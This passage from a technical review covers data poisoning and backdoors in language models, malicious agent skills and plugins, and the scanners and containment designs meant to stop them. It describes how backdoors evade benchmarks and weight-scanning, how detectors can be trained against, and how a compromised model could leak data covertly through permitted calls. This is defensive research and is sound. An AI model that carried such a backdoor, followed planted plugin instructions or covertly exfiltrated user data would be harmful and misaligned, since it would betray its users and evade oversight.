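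This attacker needs far more control than one who plants 250 documents. The effect grew with the share of poisoned examples, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when around 75% were poisoned. This is consistent with accurate text competing with planted falsehoods, because the clean and poisoned examples gave opposite advice about the same kinds of patient. The attacker is likely to be someone who prepares most of the fine-tuning data, such as a contractor or a dishonest company.

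GPT-4o is a hosted model, so outsiders can't edit its weights, but a customer can pay to have a private version fine-tuned and build a product on it. Any harmful advice from that version would reach only the product's users.

### Insecure code from an unaltered model

An attacker can also get false output from a hosted model without changing the model at all. The backdoor that Katie Paxton-Fear planted, described earlier, made a model write unsafe code. Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, reached the same result with an unaltered ChatGPT, in two ways:

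- **A stolen account.** The attacker logs in as the victim and changes the saved preferences that ChatGPT adds to each message. As of June 2025, ChatGPT did not notify the user of such a change.
- **A malicious browser extension.** ChatGPT's genuine answer stays on the screen. When the user copies the code, the extension puts a flawed version from the attacker's own model on the clipboard.

The researchers asked 21 people with experience in programming and cybersecurity to write two short programs with ChatGPT, one to store comments from a website and one to encrypt messages. Seven of the eight people in the stolen-account test submitted programs with both planted flaws, as did ten of the 13 in the extension test. Only two people reported anything unusual, and neither recognised it as an attack.

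All 21 participants worked under attack, so the study doesn't show how many flawed programs they would have submitted without one. The model was GPT-4o, and newer models may refuse more of the malicious instructions. GPT-4o also produced some kinds of flaw, such as unrestricted file uploads, without any malicious instruction, so insecure code is poor evidence that anyone has tampered with a model. Even if the model is intact, someone could still have tampered with its output.

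### Why benchmarks miss these changes

A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of questions, so a planted falsehood affects the score only if some of the questions touch on it. MedQA, a common benchmark, has about 1,270 medical exam questions in its test set, so one changed answer moves the score by less than 0.1 percentage points. Yang, Jin and colleagues report a standard error of about 1.1 points for this test, so an attacker could corrupt a dozen of the tested facts and the drop would still look like chance.

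Backdoors are even harder to find this way, as with the data-stealing models described earlier. Dong and colleagues' adapters produced the planted text in response to fewer than 1% of ordinary questions. Their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 4 percentage points. Thirty volunteers who compared ordinary answers from clean and malicious versions could hardly tell them apart.

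The malicious adapters scored as well as the clean ones, or better, on several tests of truthfulness. Someone who chose an adapter for its truthfulness score could therefore have picked a malicious one. Because the best-known benchmarks are public, an attacker can also keep adjusting a model until it passes them.

Broad retraining is a little easier to detect. Yang, Jin and colleagues describe their clean and poisoned versions of GPT-4o as performing at the same level, but they report lower scores for the poisoned versions on some tests. On MedMCQA, another medical exam test, the version trained to discourage vaccination scored 69.9%, compared with 73.6% for its clean counterpart. On PubMedQA, which asks about research papers, the version trained to recommend dangerous drug combinations scored 61.2%, compared with 67.7%. Each gap is more than three times its standard error.

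A hospital that downloaded the poisoned version would have no clean version to compare it with, and could not tell from a score of 69.9% which advice was false. A few direct questions about vaccination would have exposed that model. But if a model had a single edited fact or an unknown trigger, the hospital would not know what to ask. This is why tests that examine the weights themselves, covered in the next section, are attractive.

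### From small models to current ones

Most of these experiments used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the edited models all had fewer than 10 billion weights. The formula works on a table of any size, but changing one table may not be enough. A much larger model may store the same fact in several places, and a model that reasons in writing before it answers may detect that the planted claim contradicts other things it has learned.

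Training adapters for larger models also takes more hardware. One consumer graphics card was enough for a model with 33 billion weights, but it would not be enough for the largest open models.

The poisoning results are better evidence about large models, because Souly and colleagues varied model size and found that it had almost no effect on the number of poisoned documents needed. Even a slow increase with size should have made their largest models harder to poison than their smallest. Still, the leading models have far more than 13 billion weights and go through much more training after pretraining. We can learn little from these experiments about what that later training would do to a backdoor.

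Retraining is the method most likely to work on current models. It changed GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 70B, both from 2024, about as thoroughly as it changed their predecessors. Developers use the same kind of training to turn a raw model into an assistant, so a model that was hard to retrain would also be hard to turn into a product. A provider can screen the data that customers submit for fine-tuning, but nobody can monitor what an attacker does with downloaded weights.

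Current assistants also look more things up. An assistant that searched for the airline's refund policy might find the correct one and override a planted falsehood. Han and colleagues suggest checking answers against a medical database for this reason, though they give no figures for how often this would correct their edited models. However, the compromised model would also read the search results and write the answer, and an attacker who controls its training could teach it to misreport those results.

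## Checking plugins and models before use

Anyone who finds a poisoned description or a planted falsehood in a plugin or model before installing it can choose not to install it. Registries, companies and users look for these problems by searching the files for suspicious patterns, having a language model read them, running the plugin in a sandbox, or confirming who published the files and that nobody has changed them since.

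### What each check can see

Suppose a trip-planning skill includes a line telling the assistant to upload the user's passport scan to a web address "to speed up check-in".

A pattern-matching scanner checks the skill's files against a list of rules, such as one for code that reads saved passwords. It is fast and cheap to run, but it would probably miss the passport line, because an attacker can word the same request in many ways. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested six skill scanners, four of which public registries use. On a set of skills with attacks written in plain language, Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% with rules alone and 96.8% when a language model also read the files.

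A language model can judge whether an instruction fits the skill's purpose. This is difficult because a legitimate travel skill may also need to send passport details to an airline. Some scanners in the study blocked a phone-call skill for sending its key back to the company that had issued it, which is how such services normally identify their customers. Yang and colleagues examined findings that had led to false alarms, and 36% of them concerned access to passwords, keys or local data. Models also miss malicious skills. In 324 of the 412 cases where Tencent's scanner AI-Infra-Guard did so, it had detected the threat and then dismissed it.

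A sandbox test records what a skill does when it runs, including the files it opens and the addresses it contacts. The test can reveal behaviour that isn't visible in the skill's own files, such as the actions of code it downloads during setup, but only if that behaviour occurs during the test.

None of these checks would expose the flight plugin that leaves out a cheaper airline if its code runs on the developer's server.

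### Scanning for malicious code

*MalTool* measured how well six scanners find malicious code. It used language models to write 1,300 malicious tools, 100 for each of 13 behaviours, and kept only tools that worked when tested. It also hid such code in 5,727 real tools and set aside 4,846 other real tools as harmless.

The study's tables for malicious tools give miss rates, not detection rates. VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus programs, had a miss rate of 1.000 for every behaviour in the first set, so it missed all 1,300 tools. The table below averages the miss rates over the 13 behaviours. The false alarm figures cover the 1,147 code repositories that contained the harmless tools.

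| Scanner | Malicious tools missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 17% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 36% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 0.6% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 59% | 38% |
| Bandit | 41% | 63% |
| All six, counting any alarm | 26% | 66% |

Two of the researchers inspected 200 of the supposedly harmless tools that had raised alarms and found nothing malicious.

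Miss rates varied widely between behaviours. Cisco's scanner missed only 5% of the tools that sent their input to a remote address, but 99% of those that saved it in a local file for later theft. It also missed every tool that inserted false records into a database like those that hold an assistant's memory, which is the behaviour closest to falsifying answers. Bandit missed only 10% of these tools, but it also flags most harmless repositories, so its alarms are weak evidence that a tool is malicious.

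The scanners seemed to do better when the malicious code was inside a real tool. All six together missed between 0.5% and 21.5% of these tools, depending on the behaviour. But they would have flagged many of the tools even without the malicious code, as they did two-thirds of the harmless repositories.

Antivirus programs mainly recognise malware that somebody has already reported, and every tool in the first set was new. The researchers could produce each tool for between 1.3 and 3.3 cents with commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker can therefore cheaply write a new version for every upload.

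### Scanning skills for code and instructions

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on attacks in both code and written instructions. It includes 3,944 malicious skills. A language model wrote 3,214 of them, and the researchers kept only those whose attack they could confirm by running the skill. Another 703 came from real registries and 27 from the scanners' own test suites. For harmless skills, they used 4,000 of the most downloaded on ClawHub.

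| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
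| VirusTotal | Many antivirus programs | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Most scanners did worse when the attack was entirely in the written instructions. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of those in instructions. Cisco's rules caught 46.9% and 18.7%, respectively. Sentry's scanner was the exception, catching 97.6% of the attacks in instructions.

Skills that put biased or false content into the assistant's answers were especially hard to find. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% of them and Cisco's scanner 32.1%, even when using a language model. Legitimate skills also tell the assistant what to write, so the scanner has to detect that the content is false or biased.

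The benchmark may make the scanners look more accurate than they are, for two reasons. The researchers kept instruction attacks that their test assistant recognised and refused, and scanners may also detect these more easily. The harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening. *After the Party* (2026), a study of the registry, reports that ClawHub uses VirusTotal, which could partly explain why VirusTotal flagged only four of these skills.

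### Whether ordinary malware scanning is enough

VirusTotal did much better on the 703 skills from real registries, catching 87.9% of them. Guo and colleagues found that 86.6% of these skills delivered conventional malware, usually through instructions for the user or assistant to install a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of that group. One could reasonably argue that registries need only the scanners they already have, because attackers are still distributing familiar malware, now through skills.

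This is a good reason to run a malware scan first, since the scan stops a common attack and rarely blocks an honest developer. But the 703 skills are weaker evidence than they seem, because two accounts published 81% of them. After Yang and colleagues removed identical copies, only 193 skills remained, and they could confirm 148 of those as malicious. A scanner that recognises one campaign's malware is therefore counted as correct hundreds of times.

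The researchers' method of finding the skills may also favour malware scanners. They started from public reports, many by security companies, and looked for related uploads. Such reports are less likely to include an attack that consists of one misleading sentence. But in the measurement of 98,380 skills described earlier, most of the malicious techniques were in the written instructions.

VirusTotal did poorly on the real skills that didn't deliver malware, catching 3 of the 18 that stole data and 3 of the 33 that stole credentials. Twelve others tried to change the assistant's goals, role or instructions. The passport line doesn't need a malicious program either, because the assistant can upload the scan with its own tools. If registries relied on malware scanning alone, attackers would have an obvious way around it.

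### A detector that also runs the skill

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, built a detector that combines several of these checks. It examines a skill in three stages:

1. A program searches the files using 58,674 rules.
2. Claude Opus 4.8 tries out the skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes, using dummy data. It carries out harmless steps, but skips dangerous ones and records what the skill asked for. Other software logs file access, network traffic and the programs that run.
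3. A group of language models weighs the evidence and gives a verdict, citing the lines or log entries that support it.

The third stage has to distinguish between what the skill did, what it requested, and what the testing model only mentioned. If Claude writes that it refused to send a password, that does not prove the skill tried to steal one, so the detector checks the skill's own files for the instruction.

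The researchers tested the detector on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, and varied the evidence available to the models in the last stage.

| Evidence available | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | 54 | 21 |
| Files and rule matches | 28 | 3 |
| Files and sandbox records | 63 | 5 |
| All of these | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox records helped most. They reduced false alarms by three-quarters and increased the number of malicious skills caught. With everything available, the detector caught 85% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 8.3% of the harmless ones.

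With only 60 harmless skills in the test, the actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 18%. The researchers kept identical skills from appearing in both the development and test sets, but slightly altered copies from the same campaign could have, which would make the test easier. The testing model also selects which steps to try, so a second run could produce different evidence.

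Records of what a program does can also help detect tampered MCP servers. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports that Cisco's MCP scanner caught 15.9% of malicious sessions with tampered servers and flagged 16.3% of the other sessions, which is no better than chance. Three detectors trained on examples of operating system records each caught more than 92% with a false-alarm limit of 5%. The researchers set that limit using the test data, so the detectors would probably do somewhat worse on new servers.

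Detectors often do worse on real attacks than on benchmarks. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that runs on a small local model, so a company can scan private skills without sending them to anyone. The detector caught 86.9% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench, with 5.1% false alarms, but only 73.7% of the 157 that Liu and colleagues had confirmed. On the same two sets, the detection rate of another scanner, SkillWard, fell from 60.7% to 7.1%.

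### Why most alarms are false

Malicious skills are rare in most registries, so even a very accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills and 0.16% are malicious, the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed. A scanner that catches 99% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag about 158 malicious skills and 998 harmless ones.

1. The registry has 160 malicious skills and 99,840 harmless ones.
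2. The scanner correctly flags 0.99 × 160 ≈ 158 skills.
3. It wrongly flags 0.01 × 99,840 ≈ 998 skills.
4. The share of alarms that are right is 158 / (158 + 998), or about 14%.

No scanner in the tests above did this well on both measures. The table applies some of their measured rates to the same registry.

| Scanner | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical (catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%) | 158 | 998 | 14% |
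| Sentry Skill Scanner | 157 | about 23,400 | 0.7% |
| The detector by Truong-Le and colleagues | 136 | about 8,300 | 1.6% |
| SkillLite | 139 | about 5,100 | 2.7% |
| VirusTotal | 35 | about 100 | 26% |

VirusTotal's alarms are the most reliable in the table, but it would miss 125 of the 160 malicious skills. A clean result would therefore lower the chance that a skill is malicious only slightly, from 0.16% to about 0.13%.

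The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how much of the registry is malicious. When Koi audited ClawHub in early 2026, 11.9% of its skills were malicious. At that rate, about 93% of the hypothetical scanner's alarms would be correct. The same scanner can be very useful during a mass upload but much less so a month later, when the registry has removed the fakes and a larger share of its alarms are false.

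The 0.16% figure may be too high. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills and confirmed only 95 as malicious. They judged 34 harmless and the rest either risky or impossible to classify. If only those 95 are counted, the share of malicious skills falls to just under 0.1%, and only about 9% of the hypothetical scanner's alarms would be right.

A second scanner would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If two scanners as good as the hypothetical one both had to flag a skill, they would raise about 157 correct alarms and only 10 false ones. In practice, scanners often make mistakes on the same skills, such as those that handle passwords. They also miss different attacks, so requiring them to agree lets more malicious skills through. When Guo and colleagues required three tools to agree, false alarms fell to between 1.2% and 1.6%, but the combined check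 caught only about 36% of malicious skills.

Registries have not solved this problem. *After the Party* reports that the three scanners on ClawHub gave conflicting verdicts on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills all three had checked. Reports from NVIDIA's SkillSpector, a scanner ClawHub uses, advised against installing 45.8% of the skills for which Yang and colleagues could get them. Users who see warnings on almost half of skills will probably learn to ignore them. Favourable verdicts are unreliable too, since one of the TrojanPony fakes had received three.

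A scanner can raise fewer false alarms if its operators accept that it will miss more attacks. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) used a small model to pick out the five passages in each skill that drew most of its attention, and had a larger model read only those. They set the alarm threshold high enough to avoid any false alarms in laboratory tests, where the method caught 11 of 21 malicious skills. Scanning 134,934 real skills cost about $34.

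Two of the researchers then reviewed 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 as malicious. They classed 80 as security-testing tools and 27 as false alarms, and could not settle the other 121. The paper's precision of 83% includes only the malicious skills and the false alarms. Reviewers confirmed 36% of all 359 alarms, a rate that still leaves a registry's staff with a manageable workload.

### Signatures, pinned versions and provenance

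A registry can also check where a plugin came from, without judging its behaviour. If the developer signs the plugin's files, users can confirm who signed them and that nobody has changed them since. This would expose a file that someone altered on a download site, but a signature doesn't show that a file is safe. A criminal can sign malware with their own key, or steal an honest developer's key and sign it in that developer's name.

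Pinning a plugin's version keeps out later changes to its files only if the assistant checks the files it receives, as Plugin4Shell showed. Pinning also leaves users with any security flaws in the old version until somebody reviews and approves an update.

A provenance record is a statement, usually signed, of how a file was produced. For software, it names the version of the source code and the system that built the package. The attacker in the LiteLLM case seems to have uploaded packages directly, so a user who required a valid record linking each package to LiteLLM's public source code could have rejected them. If the attacker had instead altered the official build system, the record might have looked genuine.

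A model's provenance record would name the base model, the training data and the training program. These claims are harder to check than similar claims about software. An outsider can often rebuild a program from its source code and compare the result, but retraining a large model is very expensive and rarely gives exactly the same weights. Even a complete and accurate record could list a dataset containing 250 poisoned documents that nobody had detected.

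Signatures also depend on the user knowing whose signature to expect. A signature from the real EleutherAI would have distinguished its model from the PoisonGPT copy. But "EleuterAI" could have signed its copy too, and a user who didn't notice the missing letter would have seen a valid signature.

### Scanning a model's files

A model file scanner checks a download for executable code. In older formats that can carry code, the scanner can list the stored instructions without running them and flag any that start another program or open a network connection. A user can avoid the risk of embedded code by choosing a format such as safetensors, which stores the weights as plain data.

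The scanner should also examine any setup scripts and the chat template, since attackers have used both. Malspark found its five malicious models by scanning repositories in this way. But a file scanner can't detect a backdoor in a model's weights.

### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

If the original model is available, the simplest test is to subtract its weights from those of the suspect copy. An edit made with the formula from the previous section changes only one table of weights, and every row of the difference is a multiple of the row kᵀ. Ordinary retraining would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. The test doesn't depend on a trigger, so it can expose an edit like PoisonGPT's, which had none.

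Comparing a copy of a model with the original can miss a small edit that an attacker has hidden among the changes made by quantization or abliteration. The comparison also can't help if the developer trained the original model on poisoned data.

Another approach is to look for the trigger, but trying every possible phrase would take too long. GPT-2, an older model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 127 trillion possible three-token sequences. Testing them all at 1,000 per second would take about 4,000 years. Microsoft found that an approximate trigger can also activate a backdoor, which makes the search easier, but by an unknown amount.

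*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) avoids this search by calculating a score for each token from the weights, without running the suspect model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the highest-scoring token was part of the trigger. The tester doesn't need to know that a backdoor exists or have examples of its training data.

The method assumes that the trigger contains particular tokens that leave detectable changes in the weights. A backdoor that responds to a general subject, such as any question about refunds, might have no single token that stands out. A false claim that the model repeats to everyone has no trigger to find. Even a clean model's ranking has a token at the top, so someone must still test whether that token changes the model's behaviour.

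An attacker who knows about the test can also train against it. Khilar did this with eight models, and the trigger no longer had the highest overall score in any of them. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined in each model, so a better way of combining the scores might find it. Both models in the main test have roughly 360 million weights, far fewer than models usually chosen for an assistant.

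*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers a wider range, with 18 models of 124 million to 31.3 billion weights. Its scanner compares weights, searches for triggers, measures the model's internal activity and inspects its answers. The paper recommends the scanner for deciding which models need closer examination, not for certifying a model as clean, and does not guarantee that it will find the trigger.

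The base-rate problem would be even worse for a hub that scanned every model. Suppose 100 of the 3.27 million repositories that Malspark scanned contained a backdoored model. A test that caught all 100 and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about 32,700 false alarms. A company that tests only the model it plans to use has an easier task, because it would have only one alarm to investigate. It can put the suspected trigger into prompts and check the answers and tool calls.

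## Limiting the damage a compromised part can do

Scanners miss some malicious plugins, and a backdoored model can pass every test a company runs on it. Users and developers can still set up the assistant so that a malicious part has access to little worth stealing or cannot send out what it steals.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a simple rule for this. An attacker can easily steal data through an assistant that combines three things, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta:

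- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text an attacker could have written
- a way to send information out

The travel assistant has all three, because it can read the user's mail, strangers can write to that mailbox, and it can send email. Removing any one of them stops the attack hidden in the hotel newsletter. Without access to the mailbox and the memory, the assistant has nothing worth stealing, though the user has to type in the dates from Priya's email. If the assistant opens only Priya's messages, it never reads the newsletter. If it can't send anything out, it might still follow the newsletter's instructions and collect the passport details, but they stay in the chat. Blocking email isn't enough to ensure this, because, as Willison points out, loading an image or showing the user a link to click can also carry data out.

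A malicious flight plugin with its own network access supplies two of the three things an attacker needs to steal data through the model. Its description and results are untrusted content, and it can send every argument it receives from the host straight to the attacker. The user supplies the third, private data, by connecting a mailbox. If the plugin also runs unconfined on the user's laptop, it can read private files and send them to the attacker without using the model.

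Companies fixed most of the attacks Willison lists by blocking the route that stolen data took out of the system, but they can't do this for every set of plugins that users put together. Willison therefore advises users to avoid the combination entirely, which here would mean never using the mailbox and an outsider's flight plugin in the same assistant. Most of the research below tries to make that combination safer.

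### Narrow permissions and user approval

The simplest limit is to give each plugin only the access it needs. Google's *Risks*, a catalogue of AI security risks, lists plugin permissions as the control for insecure plugins. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a host that checks an MCP server's signed credentials and then lets the model call only the tools on a fixed list. With that list in place, a flight plugin could not later add a tool for reading files, but it could still misuse whatever the host sends to its search_flights tool.

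Permissions can also cover a single call. In *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), the model declares an intent with each call, and a checker outside the model decides whether to issue a short-lived permission with a limited budget. The decision depends on the earlier steps and where the important arguments came from. In tests with GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on either AgentDojo or InjecAgent, two standard benchmarks.

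Somebody has to write the rules for such a checker, so many hosts ask the user to decide instead. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how well people make these decisions. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests from a simulated assistant, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user had allowed the assistant to send an auditor only summary totals. The assistant copied the raw invoices into a file with an ordinary name, and several steps later it asked to send the auditor that file.

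| What the approval prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated directly | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

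More information clearly helped, although the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. They would probably do worse in real use, where harmful requests are rare and people have less reason to look for them.

Standing rules can reduce the number of approval prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve every action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

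The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but this group blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions. Of its 245 unwanted actions, 148 went ahead, and participants had personally approved 133 of those. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had mostly postponed their decisions. Writing the rules also took time, and Yan found no reliable time saving overall.

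### A separate environment for each plugin

In an ordinary assistant, every plugin's text enters one context, which is why a flight plugin's description can send the model to the mailbox. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, gave each plugin its own process, memory and copy of the model. A central hub passes messages between them. If the travel assistant worked this way, it would handle a request as follows:

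1. The hub reads the user's question and plans which plugins it needs.
2. It starts the flight plugin's environment and, with the user's permission, passes on the question and the details the search needs.
3. If the model in that environment wants something from the mailbox, it has to send the hub a request in a fixed format.
4. The hub asks the user, and adds a warning if its own plan did not include this exchange.
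5. If the user agrees, the mailbox's environment does the work and returns the answer through the hub, again with the user's consent.

The researchers ran 1,598 attacks against this system and an ordinary assistant, both using GPT-4. On the ordinary assistant, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% led to a permission request, each with a warning. Between 0% and 7.6% would therefore have succeeded, depending on how many requests the user approved.

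The Lisbon request is harder than most of these cases. The dates are in Priya's email, so the hub's plan already includes the mailbox. A malicious flight plugin's request for "travel emails" might therefore not trigger a warning.

Isolation had little effect on usefulness in the researchers' tests. The isolated assistant, IsolateGPT, completed the benchmark tasks as accurately as the ordinary one, and about three-quarters of queries took less than 30% longer. But it required more work from the user. In one test, a user gave a medical plugin their health details and later booked a flight through a travel plugin that requested any personal information on record. The ordinary assistant told the travel plugin about the user's heart surgery and asthma. IsolateGPT asked for permission first, and the user refused and then had to enter the booking details by hand.

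Separating the models' contexts doesn't limit what a plugin's own code can access. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every MCP server in a container or virtual machine, with read-only files by default, none of the host's passwords or keys, and network access only to approved addresses. This should keep the flight plugin from reading the passport scan or the email plugin's key.

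### Labels that follow the data

Another approach, information-flow control, attaches labels to the data. The host records whether an attacker could have written each piece of data and who may read it. When it combines two pieces, x and y, the result gets the stricter label:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If only the user and Priya may read an email, and only the user and the airline may read the passport details, then only the user may read text built from both. Text built from trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Nobody can tell exactly which parts of the input a model used, so the host normally gives the output the combined label of everything in the model's context.

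*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses such labels in a system called FIDES and describes two main rules. The trusted-action rule allows the assistant to take a consequential action only if no untrusted text could have influenced the decision. The permitted-flow rule allows it to send data only to recipients who are allowed to read it.

If the model reads a single email from outside, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and the first rule blocks most useful actions. FIDES reduces this problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the task:

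1. The planning model reads the user's request and asks for Priya's email.
2. The host stores the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model has a second model, which has no tools, extract the travel dates. The host can restrict the second model's answer to a fixed format, such as two dates, and stores it in another variable.
4. The planning model writes a call to search_flights using that variable. The host checks the call against the rules, fills in the dates and sends it.

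A hidden instruction in the email can mislead the second model, but that model can't call tools, and if its output format is restricted, the worst it can do is return the wrong dates.

Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against an ordinary assistant, 152 prompt injections succeeded. With the rules enforced, none did, whether or not the assistant also hid text in variables. The rules therefore provided the security, and hiding text mostly restored some of the usefulness lost by enforcing them. The table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks.

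| Type of task | Ordinary assistant | Ordinary assistant with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of these failures are intended. For example, the rules treat a user's request to follow the payment instructions in a file the same way as an attack. Other failures happened because GPT-4o mixed up the variables. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so fewer tasks should fail as models improve.

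CaMeL, a similar design, has the model write its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). The host then checks where the data in each tool call came from. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that a CaMeL plan can't change in response to what the tools return. FIDES can let the planning model read a result, but then restricts what the model may do.

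Labels can also protect data from people who talk to the assistant. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who asks an assistant to fill in its section of a shared document. The assistant treats the request as ordinary teamwork and writes down someone's diagnosis. The paper's defence, FlowSeal, runs outside the assistant's main model and checks every attempt to write or share data. It cut the share of private items leaked in this attack from 52.2% to 0.5%. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences the researchers tested. They assumed the tools were honest.

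Labels become more restrictive over a long task, because whatever the assistant derives from a sensitive item inherits that item's restrictions. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this in teams of assistants that share work. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few members of the team slowed the spread of restrictive labels. Adding members also helped, but in some layouts the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the team's size. No layout prevented the problem, so somebody has to decide when the host may safely relax a label.

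### Limits on where data can go

Egress control limits where a system may send data, whatever the data is. If the host let the travel assistant's web tool open only a short list of sites, the Back-Reveal model described earlier could still encode the user's details in a web address, but the host would block the request.

This works less well against a malicious plugin, because the host has to contact the plugin to use it. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, described earlier, a list of approved addresses could have stopped the model from sending the planted secret to an outside web server. But the list would have had to allow calls to the malicious server's own tools, which were more common, regardless of what those calls contained.

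If the plugin runs on the user's laptop and gets its fares from a well-known airline service, a container can block its connections to anywhere else. If the fares come from the developer's server, the user has to allow that connection or give up the plugin.

Data can also leak through approved destinations. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives the example of a system that permits outgoing email, where a planted instruction can still make the assistant send private data in a plausible message. Egress control also makes the assistant much less useful for research, since a short list of approved sites excludes most of the web.

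### Which defences hold against which attacker

Many of these results assume an honest model and honest plugins. Kolluri and colleagues say that FIDES, CaMeL and their own design all trust the planning model and the tools, and that tool poisoning is out of scope. The threat model in *ToolFence* (2026) includes poisoned tool descriptions but not altered model weights. *Agentao* (2026) considers malicious plugins and an unreliable model, but not a malicious model.

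In Kolluri and colleagues' tests, the host let a call send data out if it met either of the two FIDES rules. Allowing a call that meets only the trusted-action rule is sensible when the model hasn't been compromised, because a call based only on the user's request is probably what the user wanted. But a backdoored model given only that request could still send the mailbox to an attacker, and the call would pass. A poisoned description could have the same effect, since the host counts descriptions as trusted.

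If the host instead applies the permitted-flow rule to every call, it doesn't matter why the model made the call. The attacker is not an approved reader of Priya's email, so the host refuses the call. Encoding the text doesn't help the attacker, because the label applies to everything the model writes after reading the email. The drawback is that the flight plugin's developer isn't an approved reader either, so the user would have to approve sending even the two dates.

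The next table compares defences against theft through tool calls. The entries are based on how each defence works, because researchers have not tested every combination.

| Defence | Planted web page or email | Malicious plugin | Compromised model, or a router that alters its replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Blocks tools outside the list | Plugin can misuse what it receives | Blocks tools outside the list |
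| User approval | Depends on the user | Depends on the user | Depends on the user |
| Separate environments | User decides on exchanges between plugins | User decides on exchanges between plugins | Host still asks, but its warnings may be false |
| Labels, with an exemption for trusted decisions | Holds | Fails if the host trusts the plugin's description | Fails |
| Labels, with the permitted-flow rule on every call | Holds | Holds | Mostly holds |
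| Egress control | Blocks unlisted destinations | Fails if the plugin can contact its author | Blocks unlisted destinations |

Private data can still leak slowly. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an observer may learn a little from which calls the assistant makes, even if none of them contains private data. A compromised model could leak information this way deliberately, for example by choosing between two permitted web pages to signal yes or no.

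None of the six defences stops a malicious router from reading the context. Nor do they stop a plugin's code from opening files, unless the separate environment also confines that code. All six depend on an honest host. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) describe the host as the last point where a program can control a tool call before it runs. They mapped published defences to the parts of the system that would have to enforce them, and found that most concentrate on the tools, leaving gaps at the host, the network connection and the supply chain.

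Some researchers plan for a dishonest model. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor meant to block forbidden calls even when the model proposes them deliberately. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as the attacker and checks each action against fixed logical rules. These checks stopped every attack in the paper's two test scenarios.

### Defences against false answers

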